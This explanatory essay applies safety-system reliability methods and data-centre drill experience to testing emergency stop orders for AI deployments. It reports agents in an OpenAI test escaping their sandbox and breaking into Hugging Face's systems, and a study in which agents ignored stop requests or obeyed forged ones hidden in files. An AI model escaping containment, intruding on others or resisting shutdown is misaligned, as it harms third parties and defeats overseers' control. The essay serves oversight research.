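In the July incident, which began without a stop order, agents in an internal OpenAI test of cyber capabilities got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, who draws on OpenAI's reports, Hugging Face's security team and agents detected the activity and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its agents four days later.

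Hugging Face could defend only its own systems. Closing them to an intruder is like cutting an agent off from a tool, except that the tool's owner does it instead of the deployer. This protects the target but leaves the model, the program and their servers running, so the agents can try somewhere else. OpenAI controlled the agents but did not yet know that they were responsible. If a regulator had been ready to order a stop during those four days, it would not have known whom to order.

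The incident also exposed a gap in Perez's list of six stop sites. OpenAI had meant to keep its roughly 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Perez treats this channel as a further place where somebody could have intervened, and a company that had tested all six sites would still have missed it. He had already called the list schematic and not exhaustive.

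### When a real stop counts as a test

Process plant operators sometimes have to decide whether a real shutdown can replace a scheduled test. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2010), a handbook of a method widely used in the Norwegian petroleum industry, explains why reliability calculations normally don't count real demands on a safety system as tests. Nobody can predict when a demand will come, and a failure discovered during one is discovered too late. But after a shutdown, the records may contain much of what a test would have shown, so the operator may need fewer manual tests.

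Hauge and colleagues attach strict conditions to this. The records must provide information equivalent to that from a proof test, typically including which equipment the shutdown activated, whether each item worked, how any failed item failed, and how long each took. The operator must also identify and separately test whatever the shutdown did not activate. For instance, a shutdown caused by high pressure may close the main valve, but it provides no evidence about a temperature sensor that can also trigger a shutdown.

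Suppose the example valve closes in a real emergency two years after its last full test. If the records show that it closed completely, on time and without leaking, the chance that it has failed drops from 0.04 to zero, as it would after a full test. The operator could reasonably start a new four-year interval from that day. If the operator keeps to the original schedule, the chance is 0.04 when the next test is due, half of what it would have been without the emergency closure. If the pipe has two shutdown valves, the records have to cover each one separately, as in a proof test of duplicated sensors.

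A real demand can also reveal faults that tests miss, such as an actuator too weak for accident conditions. Hauge and colleagues give another example, a programming error introduced during an update. A well-recorded demand is one of the few sources of evidence about such faults.

No AI regulator appears to have adopted such a rule. If one did, it could ask for the same kinds of record after a real stop order. Applied to the June withdrawal, the method gives the following comparison:

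| Process-plant record | Equivalent for an AI stop | What the public accounts of June contain |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment activated | Every stop site and partner that received the instruction | Anthropic's website, its interface for programs, and AWS |
| Result | Whether each one refused all later requests | Users lost access to Fable 5, and Netlify's requests failed |
| Response time | Time from the order to the last request answered, for each site and partner | At most about 4 hours 40 minutes for users of Fable 5, with no separate time for AWS |
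| Failures found | Missed copies, restarts, unfinished tool calls | None mentioned |
| Parts not activated | Anything that still needs its own test | No sign that Anthropic had to cut tool access, customers' servers, hardware or power |

From these accounts, a regulator could credit Anthropic with making a model unavailable through its main channels, but could not assume that no copy was missed, because "none mentioned" may mean that nobody looked. Anthropic's logs might fill many of the gaps, including the time of the last request the model answered. They would not show what customers' agents did next, so a regulator would also need the deployers' records to find that out.

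The warning Anthropic received also limits what we can learn from the stop. A real demand should be a better test than the nuclear ones, in which workers had just lubricated or moved the valves, because nobody can prepare for it. But Anthropic had more than four hours between the telephone call and the written directive, during working hours on a Friday. Its staff could have used that time to find the right people, check their credentials and contact AWS. An order that arrived without warning on a Sunday night might take longer to carry out.

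A company should also decide in advance which real stops will count as tests. If it chooses afterwards, it will be tempted to report the ones that went smoothly as tests and the others as incidents. It would have to record every stop order in the same way, including any that failed, and repair the faults before counting the stop as a test. The July intrusion would not count as a test of OpenAI's stop procedure, because OpenAI cannot have been using the procedure while it did not know that the agents were its own. The intrusion would belong in the record of how long the company takes to discover that it has something to stop, which in this case was four days.

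## Stopping part of a deployment compared with testing part of what can fail

A company can't schedule real stop orders, so most of its evidence will come from drills, and most drills will stop only part of the deployment. The deployment share is the easiest figure to report because anyone can read it off a traffic graph. But the regulator needs to know the coverage, and a drill can have a large deployment share and low coverage, or the reverse.

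Suppose a company runs its model on 200 server groups (sets of servers that start and stop together), with 20 groups in each of ten regions. In one drill, its engineers set the load balancers, which distribute incoming requests, to refuse all requests meant for 180 of the groups. Traffic falls by 90%, but the servers are still running, and so are any agents already working on them. Nobody has used the emergency credentials or called a partner cloud, and the software that replaces failed servers has not had to replace any.

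In another drill, the engineers stop a translation service that handles only 1% of the traffic but runs in every region and on a partner's cloud, and includes agents that can use tools. They find and shut down every copy, have the partner do the same, cut off the tools, cancel the scheduled jobs and check that nothing starts again. Few customers would notice this drill, but it could reveal most of the failures that would prevent the engineers from stopping the whole deployment.

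The example valve shows how far a regulator could misjudge PFDavg by mistaking the deployment share for coverage. At the same test intervals as before, a coverage of 0.9 gives a PFDavg of about 0.006, which is in the SIL 2 band. If the true coverage is 0.2, the PFDavg is 0.0325, which is about five times as high and only in the SIL 1 band.

### The same share with different coverage

Internet companies have rehearsed the loss of data centres for years, and some have published the results. These exercises involve many of the same steps as a stop drill, but the companies want the service to keep running while part of it is down.

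In *Maelstrom*, Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues describe two exercises at Facebook (now Meta) that each take a data centre out of service. In drain tests, which ran several times a week, software redirects user traffic to other data centres without users noticing. In storm tests, which ran every quarter, engineers also stop all calls between internal services, halt the copying of data and isolate the building's network. Both tests can stop the same share of the deployment, but a storm test can also reveal services elsewhere that still rely on the data centre after user traffic has been redirected.

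Meta (2023) reports that for about ten years it had run storm tests, which disconnected a whole region (a site with five or six data-centre buildings) but left the servers running. It had never shut a region down. In 2022, problems with the European power grid meant that it might have to. It developed a new drill, the Power Storm, in which it powers down every server in a region and then restores them.

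The first version of this drill exposed a fault in the orchestrator, the software that starts and stops programs on the servers. The orchestrator was supposed to manage the shutdown, but it also shut down on the same signal, so it stopped before it had stopped everything else. The earlier exercises could not have revealed this fault because they never sent the signal.

A test can reach every region and still miss a fault, as an outage at Google in June 2025 shows. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google had introduced new code one region at a time, a standard way to catch faults early. The faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made such a change during the rollout. If we treat the rollout as a test, its deployment share was 100%, but it could not have revealed this fault.

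### Four drills compared

The company with 200 server groups could choose among several kinds of drill. The shares in the table are illustrative. The other columns draw on the ways a stop can fail that the retailer's agent and the June withdrawal showed.

| Drill | Deployment share | Failures it can reveal | Failures it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one region | 10% | Servers in that region that restart or do not shut down | Forgotten copies elsewhere, partner clouds that do not respond |
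| Stop one customer | 0.1% | No way to select a user, agents that switch to another tool or model, scheduled jobs | Faults in shutting down whole server groups |
| Stop one model version everywhere | 3% | Forgotten copies, expired credentials and unreachable partners in any region | Faults that affect only other versions |
| Send the order but do not execute it | 0% | Wrong contacts, lack of authority, slow decisions | Anything that goes wrong once the shutdown begins |

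Stopping one region is the most familiar of these drills, and cloud companies already have the equipment for it, but that equipment normally moves the work to other regions. *How Netflix does failovers in 7 minutes flat* describes how Netflix reserves capacity in all three of its regions so that if one fails, the others can absorb its traffic. If an AI company lets requests move this way, its regional drill tests whether servers shut down but not whether the company can refuse service. To test that, it would have to block the requests from moving, and customers would notice.

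A regional drill also has to track internal traffic, not just customer traffic. When Facebook emptied a data centre during a real disaster, the main website's traffic was gone after ten minutes, all user-facing traffic after 40 and traffic from internal services after 110, according to Veeraraghavan and colleagues. An inspector who watched only user-facing traffic would have recorded the end of the stop 70 minutes too early. In an AI company, the internal work may be the dangerous part. The agents that entered Hugging Face came from an internal OpenAI test, so a graph of customer traffic would not have included them.

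Refusing new work and ending old work can also take very different amounts of time. In a drain test of Facebook's messaging service, redirecting new sessions took three minutes and clearing the established ones took 61. Part of that hour was deliberate, because too many users reconnecting at once could have overloaded other data centres. A company under a stop order doesn't need its users to reconnect, so it could cut them off faster, but it still needs to measure both times.

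A drill with a single customer affects the fewest people and lets the company trace an agent's actions the furthest. If the customer agrees in advance, the company can compare its own logs with the customer's to see whether the agent's program retried, switched models or left a payment unfinished. The drill also tests whether the company can stop one user while serving everyone else. However, it only tests selecting users by account, while the June 2026 order required selecting them by nationality.

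Stopping one model version everywhere probably has the highest coverage of the four, even though the version may carry little traffic. Every region and partner has to act, so the test can reveal a forgotten copy or an expired key at any of them. The company should choose a version that customers still use, with agents and tools attached, because an abandoned version may have no tasks to interrupt.

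A stop that works on one version may still fail on another. Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, describes such a failure in its "killswitch", a mechanism for quickly disabling a faulty traffic rule. Staff had used it successfully several times. In December 2025 they followed the same procedure for a type of rule they had never used it on. The killswitch disabled the rule, but the next piece of code looked for the rule's result, found nothing and produced an error. The incident lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The earlier uses were evidence only that the killswitch worked on the types of rule it had been applied to.

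A drill in which nobody executes the stop order is like a test of a shutdown loop that ends just before the solenoid. It stops none of the deployment, but it can reveal that the person on call doesn't answer, that the partner's emergency address is out of date, or that three managers each believe another has to approve the stop. If staff also log in to the stop tool, the drill also checks whether their credentials work.

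The share of the response time that such a drill measures depends on the stop. During Google's June 2025 outage, engineers used a "red-button" to disable the part of the service that was failing. According to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* (2025), the button was ready about 25 minutes after the incident began, and Google completed the rollout within 40 minutes. A drill that ended once the button was ready would have measured most of that time but left out the rollout.

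A company could combine two of these drills, for example by sending a real order to everyone but executing it for only one version. This would test the decision and the contacts as well as the shutdown, with little extra effort. None of the four drills would show whether the company could still run its stop tools if the whole deployment were off.

### What a random sample can rule out

The share of a deployment that a drill covers does matter for faults that affect some server groups and not others. If a drill tries to stop 20 of the 200 groups and all 20 stop, the result is also evidence about the other 180, provided the company chose the 20 at random.

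Imagine that 27 of the 200 groups are faulty and would not stop. The chance that 20 randomly chosen groups include none of the 27 is

(173/200) × (172/199) × … × (154/181) ≈ 0.047

Each fraction is the chance that the next group chosen is sound. If 27 groups were faulty, a drill on 20 groups would therefore find at least one of them more than 95% of the time. The drill found none, so the company can rule out 27 or more faulty groups at 95% confidence. It can't rule out 26, because the drill would miss all of them about 5.3% of the time. The 95% describes how often the method would catch such a problem, not the probability that fewer than 27 groups are faulty, which would also depend on what the regulator believed before the drill.

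Larger samples give the following results, if every group in the sample stops:

| Groups stopped | Deployment share | Faulty groups ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 27 or more |
| 50 | 25% | 11 or more |
| 100 | 50% | 5 or more |
| 180 | 90% | 2 or more |
| 190 | 95% | 1 or more |

A drill on a tenth of the groups is therefore likely to detect a widespread problem but miss one that affects only a few groups. To rule out even a single faulty group, the company has to stop nearly all of them.

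The calculation holds only if the company chooses groups at random from a complete list. If the list omits eight groups, the company could stop all 200 listed groups without learning that those eight exist. It would have to look for them in another way, for instance by comparing the list with its electricity use, its cloud bills or the addresses from which the model's answers come.

Companies also have good reasons not to choose test sites at random. To prepare for disconnecting its main site in San Jose, the file-storage company Dropbox practised in Dallas, where there were few critical services and a mistake would do less harm (Hardson-Hurley, Delinger and Pham, 2022, *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness*). Meta likewise tried its first Power Storm in a small region. Testing at such sites is safer, but they may also have the fewest faults.

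Small sites can also behave differently from large ones. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Hochstein, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that, in the June 2025 outage, so many tasks restarted together in some of its larger regions that they overloaded the database they all needed. During a drill in a small region, the tasks might have restarted smoothly and given Google no warning. For an AI company, such an overload would come after the stop, when it restarts the model.

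How the 20 groups are spread also matters. Suppose one of the ten regions has a wrong setting that prevents all 20 of its groups from stopping. If the company stops one region chosen at random, it has a 90% chance of missing the fault. If it stops 20 groups chosen at random from all ten regions, that chance falls to about 11%. Both drills have a deployment share of 10%, but the first tests only one region's settings. The second is more work, though it may disturb customers less, since every region keeps 90% of its capacity on average.

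An ideal sample of server groups cannot make up for low coverage. A drill that only turns traffic away will not reveal that a group restarts after a shutdown, even if the company includes that group. The sampling calculation applies separately to each kind of fault that the drill could reveal in the groups it stops.

### Why stopping all 200 groups is harder

The sampling argument puts an upper limit on the number of faulty groups, but a complete stop requires that there are none. Passing a drill on a few groups is therefore much easier than carrying out the real order would be.

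If each group independently has a 1% chance of failing to stop, a drill on 20 groups succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82%. An order to stop all 200 succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. On average, two groups would still be running after such an order. With the same equipment and staff, the company would usually pass the drill but fail to stop the whole deployment when ordered to.

| Chance that each group fails to stop | Drill on 20 groups succeeds | Stop of all 200 succeeds |
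|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 82% |
| 1 in 4,900 | 99.6% | 96% |

The last row matches the regulator's original estimate that an order to stop everything would fail one time in 25. Passing the drill does little to distinguish this company from the one in the first row. If the regulator thought the two descriptions equally likely, a successful drill on 20 groups would raise the probability of the better one from 50% to only 55%, while a successful stop of all 200 would raise it to 88%.

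Whether two remaining groups count as a failure depends on the purpose of the order. If the regulator wants to reduce the number of people using an unsafe product, stopping 198 of 200 groups achieves nearly all of that reduction. If it wants to contain agents that can copy their work to other servers, one remaining group may be enough to defeat the order. The regulator should decide on the purpose before the drill so that the company knows what counts as a pass.

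Sending the command again may also help if the 1% comes from passing faults, such as lost network messages. If the company resends it to the groups that did not respond, each group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing twice, and all 200 groups stop 98% of the time. If the cause is an expired key or a wrong setting, the second command will fail for the same reason. Drill records therefore need to show which groups required another attempt and why, even if all stopped in the end.

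These figures depend heavily on the groups failing independently. If the groups instead shared every fault, either all 200 would stop or none would. The drill and the full stop would then both succeed 99% of the time, and a drill on one group would be as informative as a drill on all of them. Real deployments are between these extremes, because the groups run much the same software but differ in age, location and settings.

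A small drill finds a fault most easily when all the groups share it, like the wrong equation that made a whole group of nuclear valves too weak. But it can miss a problem with a shared dependency, which is something every group needs and which works normally as long as most of the deployment is running. A drill on 20 groups can therefore succeed every time and the full stop can still fail.

### Stop tools that depend on the deployment

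On 4 October 2021, Facebook accidentally disconnected all of its data centres from one another and from the internet. According to Facebook (2021), an engineer ran a command during routine maintenance to check the capacity of the backbone, the network that connects the data centres. The command took down every connection in the backbone. An auditing tool should have blocked it but had a bug.

The loss of the backbone then made Facebook's name servers unreachable. These servers translate web names into the numerical addresses that computers use. They are designed to withdraw from the internet if they can't reach the data centres, since that normally means their own connection is faulty. This rule works well when one location has a problem, because users go to another. This time every location lost contact, so all of them withdrew, even though the name servers were still working.

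Engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the ordinary network, and the separate emergency network was down too. Many of the internal programs they normally used to investigate outages didn't work because they depended on the missing name servers. The company had to send people to the buildings, where strict security made it slow to get in and the equipment was hard to modify even in person. The outage lasted about six hours (Richard, 2022, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*).

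Facebook's storm drills had taken services, data centres and entire regions offline, but never the whole backbone. In each drill, the rest of the network had kept the name servers and repair tools available. Repeating the drill in every region would not have exposed their dependence on the backbone, and disconnecting nine regions out of ten might not have either, if the tenth was enough to keep the tools working. Drills can have zero coverage of this kind of dependency until they take every part offline at once.

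The storm drills did help with the restart, which they had exercised. Facebook expected a surge when it brought everything back, with power use at single data centres jumping by tens of megawatts. Its staff had practised managing such increases in the drills, and the services returned without another major failure. The company itself judged that the drills helped, but this fits the events, since regaining access was the hard part and the restart went comparatively well.

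An AI company could have the same weakness in its stop procedure. Its engineers might use an agent built on the company's own model to find running copies and write the commands that stop them. During a drill that stops 5% of the traffic, this agent keeps running on the other 95%. A full stop could shut the agent down halfway through, leaving some servers running and nobody sure which ones. Staff logins, chat channels and monitoring screens could also go down if they run on the servers being stopped.

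Cutting the network too early would cause a similar problem. In Facebook's outage, the machines were still running but unreachable. If a company disconnected its data centres before shutting down the model, users would lose access and the stop would look complete from outside, but agents already running there could continue any work that didn't need an outside connection. The company could also no longer stop them remotely.

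Facebook allowed for such risks in parts of its tooling. The software that empties a data centre runs in several locations, which protects it against the loss of one or more data centres, but not against an order that covers them all. Veeraraghavan and colleagues also mention a minimal version that engineers can start from any development server. After the first Power Storm, Meta concluded that the orchestrator must be immune to the signals it manages. An AI company that follows this advice also needs somebody to shut down the orchestrator last, or lock it, because an orchestrator that survives the stop could start the model again.

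Cloudflare described the same difficulty in 2026. It protects its internal systems with its own products, so a network-wide outage can leave staff without the tools they need to repair it. The company created backup logins for 18 key services, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 of its staff practised using them. A drill like this stops nothing, so its deployment share is zero, yet it can reveal a failure that no regional shutdown would. It reveals less if the organisers leave the normal logins on, because someone may use them without thinking.

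### When tests of every part miss the whole

Cloudflare had learned earlier how much a series of partial tests can miss. It runs the website and interfaces that customers use to change their settings from three data centres in Oregon. The most important services belonged to a "high availability" cluster spread over all three, so that they would keep running if any one site failed. *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* (Prince, 2023) describes what happened when the largest site lost power in November 2023.

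Before the outage, Cloudflare had taken offline each of the two smaller sites, both of them together, and the high-availability part of the largest site. These tests had stopped every part of the cluster at least once. But the company had never switched off the whole of the largest site, which also housed two log-processing services outside the cluster. Some services in the cluster depended on those two services, which kept running in every test, so the tests didn't reveal the dependency.

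Most of the affected functions came back after about six hours, while others took until the second day after the power failed. The shares of the cluster stopped in each test would have added up to 100%. A regulator should therefore ask what kept running during each test, as well as what stopped.

The same site lost power again in March 2024. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman (2024), in *Major data center power failure (again)*, report that the customer website and programming interfaces were working normally within seven minutes, without anyone intervening. In February, Cloudflare had run a "cut test" of its automatic switch to the other sites, which exposed a flaw in log delivery that it fixed before the power failed. Cloudflare had also spent months moving databases and adding capacity, so the test doesn't fully account for the quick recovery. The analytics service still depended on the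 failed site, as the company knew, and did not fully recover until later that day.

Sometimes a partial drill fails where a larger one succeeds. Dropbox's site in Dallas had two buildings, and in the first practice run the company unplugged only one. It had planned to keep that building unplugged for 30 minutes but ended the test after about four because service to customers was getting worse. Programs in the other building were still trying to reach storage equipment in the unplugged one. A few weeks later, Dropbox unplugged both buildings for the full 30 minutes without any effect on customers.

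Hardson-Hurley and colleagues explain that the buildings depended on each other so much that losing one was worse than losing both. Dropbox had also improved its procedure by moving work away from the critical local services beforehand, so the two runs are not perfectly comparable. Dropbox stayed available when it unplugged San Jose in November 2021.

Half-stopped systems could cause similar trouble in an AI drill. If the company stops the model but leaves the agents' programs running, those programs may repeat their requests so often that the remaining servers slow down. This would be a real fault in the drill and could harm customers, but it would not necessarily show that a complete stop would fail. A real stop can also end up half finished, and a company that has only seen its stop procedure run to the end does not know what would happen then. In May 2020, the program that moved Dropbox's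 service between sites crashed partway through, and the service was down for 47 minutes.

To look for shared dependencies without stopping everything, the company could stop a single model version while its drill team works from outside the company's network, without the usual logins, name servers, chat or internal agents. If the team can still find and stop every copy of that version, the stop probably does not depend on those services. This raises the drill's coverage without stopping more of the deployment.

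The method works best if the company blocks everything by default and allows the team only what the written procedure lists. Blocking only the known dependencies would miss others, such as the two log-processing services in Oregon. Even with everything blocked, the drill would cover only what the team uses directly. For example, a partner's stop tool might rely on the company's login service, which would still be running during the drill.

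## Software faults, frequent changes and systems that can recognise a drill

The valve formula assumes that failures arise at a constant rate, that the equipment stays the same between tests, and that it behaves the same way in a test as in a real demand. These assumptions are often close enough for valves, and engineers can allow for the difference when they are not. They fit an AI deployment less well, because it consists mostly of software, its operators change it frequently, and its models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use.

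### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508 divides failures into random hardware failures, which occur at unpredictable times when parts corrode, wear out or break, and systematic failures, which come from mistakes in a design, program or procedure. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* quotes these definitions and points out that they make every software failure systematic.

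Proof-test coverage suits random failures because they occur at a rate that an engineer can split between failures the test reveals and failures it misses. A software fault has no such rate, because it is in every copy of the program from the day of installation and does not get worse with use.

The standards committee deliberately left systematic failures out of the probability calculation. According to exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, it thought a design change could fix such a failure permanently. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls the subject controversial and explains that IEC 61508 instead gives a component a "systematic capability", a non-numerical rating of how suitable it is for a safety function with a given SIL.

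Most of the ways an AI stop can fail are systematic. A forgotten copy, an expired key, an automatic restart and a missing legal power all come from somebody's mistake or omission. Broken hardware matters less than it does in a chemical plant, because a model can't run on a failed server. If a company applied a valve-style coverage factor to its stop drills, the calculation would therefore leave out most of what can go wrong.

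Researchers in software reliability hold that systematic failures can have probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, argue that "systematic" describes only how a fault causes a failure. If a program fails on a particular input, it will fail on that input every time until somebody removes the fault. But nobody knows which inputs will arrive or which of them would trigger a fault, so the failures users see are uncertain.

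Cloudflare's killswitch, for example, worked on some types of traffic rule and failed on another. If one emergency in 50 involved that type, the killswitch would fail with probability 0.02 per emergency, even though nothing in the software is random.

This probability differs from PFDavg, which measures the share of time that equipment is unable to act. The killswitch could act at any time, but in one situation it did the wrong thing. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* shows that, under a strict reading of the definitions, software that restarts between widely spaced demands has a PFDavg of zero, however often it fails when called on. A regulator assessing an AI stop needs to consider both the chance that something is not working when the stop order arrives and the chance that the procedure is wrong for that order.

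*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* is more sceptical about such figures, though it notes that IEC 61508-3 recommends probabilistic testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4. Part of the dispute is about how reliable the software has to be. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, agree that testing cannot demonstrate the levels demanded of aircraft controls, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, but they consider the statistical methods suitable for more modest targets. Requiring a stop order to work 99 times in 100 is a modest target, so the main difficulty is getting enough drills.

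### How much a run of clean drills shows

Suppose a company stops its whole deployment once a month for a year, and all twelve drills succeed. Assume for now that the drills are independent and that each is like a real stop order. If the chance of failure each time is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.22, twelve successes would happen only about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.22)¹² ≈ 0.05

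The company can therefore rule out a failure probability above about 22% at 95% confidence. It cannot rule out 20%, which is five times the regulator's original estimate of one failure in 25. Lower limits need many more drills, all of them successful:

| Failure probability to rule out | Drills needed for 95% confidence | Drills needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 25 | 74 | 113 |
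| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At one drill a month, 74 drills take about six years and 4,603 take about 384 years. A company could automate small drills and run several a day, but these would provide evidence only about the failures that a small drill can reveal.

The 22% is an upper limit, not a best estimate. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what an observer believes and adjusts it as results come in. A regulator might start with no opinion, treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After twelve successful drills, the regulator would put the chance that the next drill fails at 1 in 14, or about 7%, and the chance that at least one of the next 13 fails at 50%.

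Regulators usually have some opinion, and its details affect how much a clean drill is worth. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, break the failure probability into the chance that the software has a fault and the chance that faulty software fails on a given demand. Three regulators could then all start from one failure in 25 and draw different conclusions from the same drills:

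| What the regulator believes about the stop procedure | Before any drill | After 1 success | After 12 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% chance of a fault that defeats every stop | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% chance of a fault that defeats one stop in five | 0.04 | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| Certain to have a fault that defeats one stop in 25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A single good drill is thus very informative about a fault that would show up every time, such as an expired key that every stop needs, but gives little information about a fault that depends on an unusual combination of circumstances. Such faults can be common. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper cites data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

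All these figures depend on the drills being independent. If the company repeats one scenario twelve times, with the same staff, model and region, the software will probably do the same thing each time. In the extreme case, the twelve drills are equivalent to a single drill, and its success rules out only a failure probability above 95%.

The drills also have to be representative. Under the strict condition in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), each case must be as likely to come up in testing as in real operation. For a chemical reactor's protection system, engineers can study how often temperature and pressure rise in different ways. But real AI stop orders are so rare that nobody knows how often they will arrive at night, affect only one model or require a company to select users by nationality. A company can vary these conditions from drill to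 drill, but it has to guess the proportions, so the numbers in the table of drills are best read as minimums.

A company that cannot stop everything at once might test each step separately. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) describes a method that derives a conservative limit for a whole system from failure-free tests of its parts. If a stop has four steps that must all work, twelve failure-free tests of each step give the same 22% limit as twelve of the whole stop. This holds only if the steps fail independently and each works the same way alone as with the others. Cloudflare's tests in Oregon did not meet this condition, because services that the cluster needed were still running during each test.

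Suppose the first drill fails, the company fixes the cause, and the next twelve succeed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work showing that it is more conservative to count the failure and assume that the fix changed nothing than to discard the failure because the fault has gone. Discarding it would give the 22% limit, while counting one failure in 13 drills gives about 32%. With the failure counted, the company would need a total of 19 successes to claim 22%.

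Even this may be too generous. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm that fault could do. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

### When a drill describes an older system

A valve's earlier test record is still useful after a technician replaces a worn seal, because the design is the same. Removing a software fault changes the design, and *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* says that changed software "constitutes a new item", so on a strict reading its earlier test record no longer counts.

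Companies also change AI deployments for reasons that have nothing to do with stopping them. The following examples are illustrative:

| Change since the last drill | What the drill showed | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| A new model replaces the old one | Agents ended their tasks when told to | Whether agents built on the new model do the same |
| Another cloud partner offers the model | Every partner then on the list stopped its copies | Whether the new partner's emergency contact and stop tool work |
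| Agents receive wider permissions | Revoking two passwords cut off all their tools | Whether agents can still use a third tool with its own password |
| Engineers change the restart settings | Stopped servers stayed off | Whether the servers now start again by themselves |

The June 2026 withdrawal, for instance, is evidence that AWS could act on a request from Anthropic, but it would not show whether a partner that began offering the models in August could do the same. The people who run the deployment may not think of adding a partner or widening an agent's permissions as affecting safety, because the first is a commercial decision and the second makes the agent more useful.

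A change to the system can cause a hidden failure in an emergency stop, much as corrosion can in a valve. If a company makes 50 relevant changes a year and one in 2,500 breaks the stop unnoticed, it has 0.02 hidden failures a year, the same as the example valve. If one change in 100 does so, the rate is 0.5 a year, and with a yearly full drill the stop would be broken about 21% of the time on average. Quarterly drills would reduce this to 6% and monthly drills to 2%. Nobody appears to have published how often such changes break a stop, so a regulator cannot yet say which of these rates is typical.

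The failures would not arrive at a constant rate either, because companies release many changes together in each new version. For example, a company might release a new version at the start of each quarter, each with a 5% chance of breaking the stop, and hold one full drill a year. The stop would then be broken 12% of the time on average if the drill came just before the January release, and 7% if it came just after. The valve formula gives the same result for both schedules because it uses only the interval between tests.

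Repeating every drill after every change would be impractical, so somebody has to decide which changes are small enough to ignore. Littlewood and Strigini considered this problem in 1993, when they asked how far experience with one product supports claims about a similar one. They concluded that software engineers had no convincing measure of similarity. In their later paper they add that failure-free operation in one context is usually no basis for extrapolating to a similar one, because a tiny difference in input can make a digital system behave quite differently.

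They do suggest reducing the problem by keeping the interactions between parts simple and safety functions as separate as possible from the main system. An AI company could apply this by giving its stop tools their own servers, logins and software, and changing them rarely. A new model would then leave most of the stop procedure unchanged, and the company would mainly need to retest how agents built on that model respond and whether the tools can find every copy of it. If the stop tools share the deployment's ordinary software, almost any release could affect them.

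### Asking an agent to stop

Agents' responses to stop requests are one of the few parts of this problem that have been measured. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents stop when told to in the middle of a task. They cut off a record of an agent at work, inserted a request to stop, and had a model continue from there. The model could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. Simply continuing the task also counted as non-compliance.

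The researchers used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair bugs in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, in which agents carry out tasks by typing commands; and SWE-chat, which contains recorded sessions of developers working with an agent. They tested six requests, including a plain instruction to stop, a notice that the task had been cancelled and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. With ten points of interruption and seven models, there were 63,000 trials.

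In additional runs on the two benchmarks, the researchers removed the signature check, so the agent could not verify who had sent a stop request. They also hid forged stop requests, which the agent should not obey, in files and query results that it read while working.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench 2 without signature check | Forged requests obeyed |
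|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

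(The percentages are rates of non-compliance with genuine requests.)

The models usually stopped, but how often they failed to do so depended heavily on the setting. Qwen's failure rate was 13 times as high on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench. The wording of the instruction also mattered. On the developer sessions, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain instructions to stop, three times its overall failure rate there. A company that tested one kind of task with one wording could easily get a misleading figure. The researchers caution that the three collections use different interfaces and scoring rules, so the tasks themselves may not explain all of the difference.

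Removing the signature check changed the results as much as changing the model did. Without the check, Fable 5's recorded failure rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 0% to 23%. An agent may therefore respond differently to a stop after a company updates the program around the model, even if the model stays the same. Ignoring an unsigned request can be justified, because an agent that obeys forged requests lets outsiders interrupt its work. Gemini rarely ignored a genuine request but obeyed most of the forged ones.

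In the developer sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. The stated reason in some responses was that the task was nearly finished or that the model still had to submit its work. On the two benchmarks, most non-compliant responses contained no refusal and just issued the next command, so a company that counted only explicit refusals would miss most of the failures.

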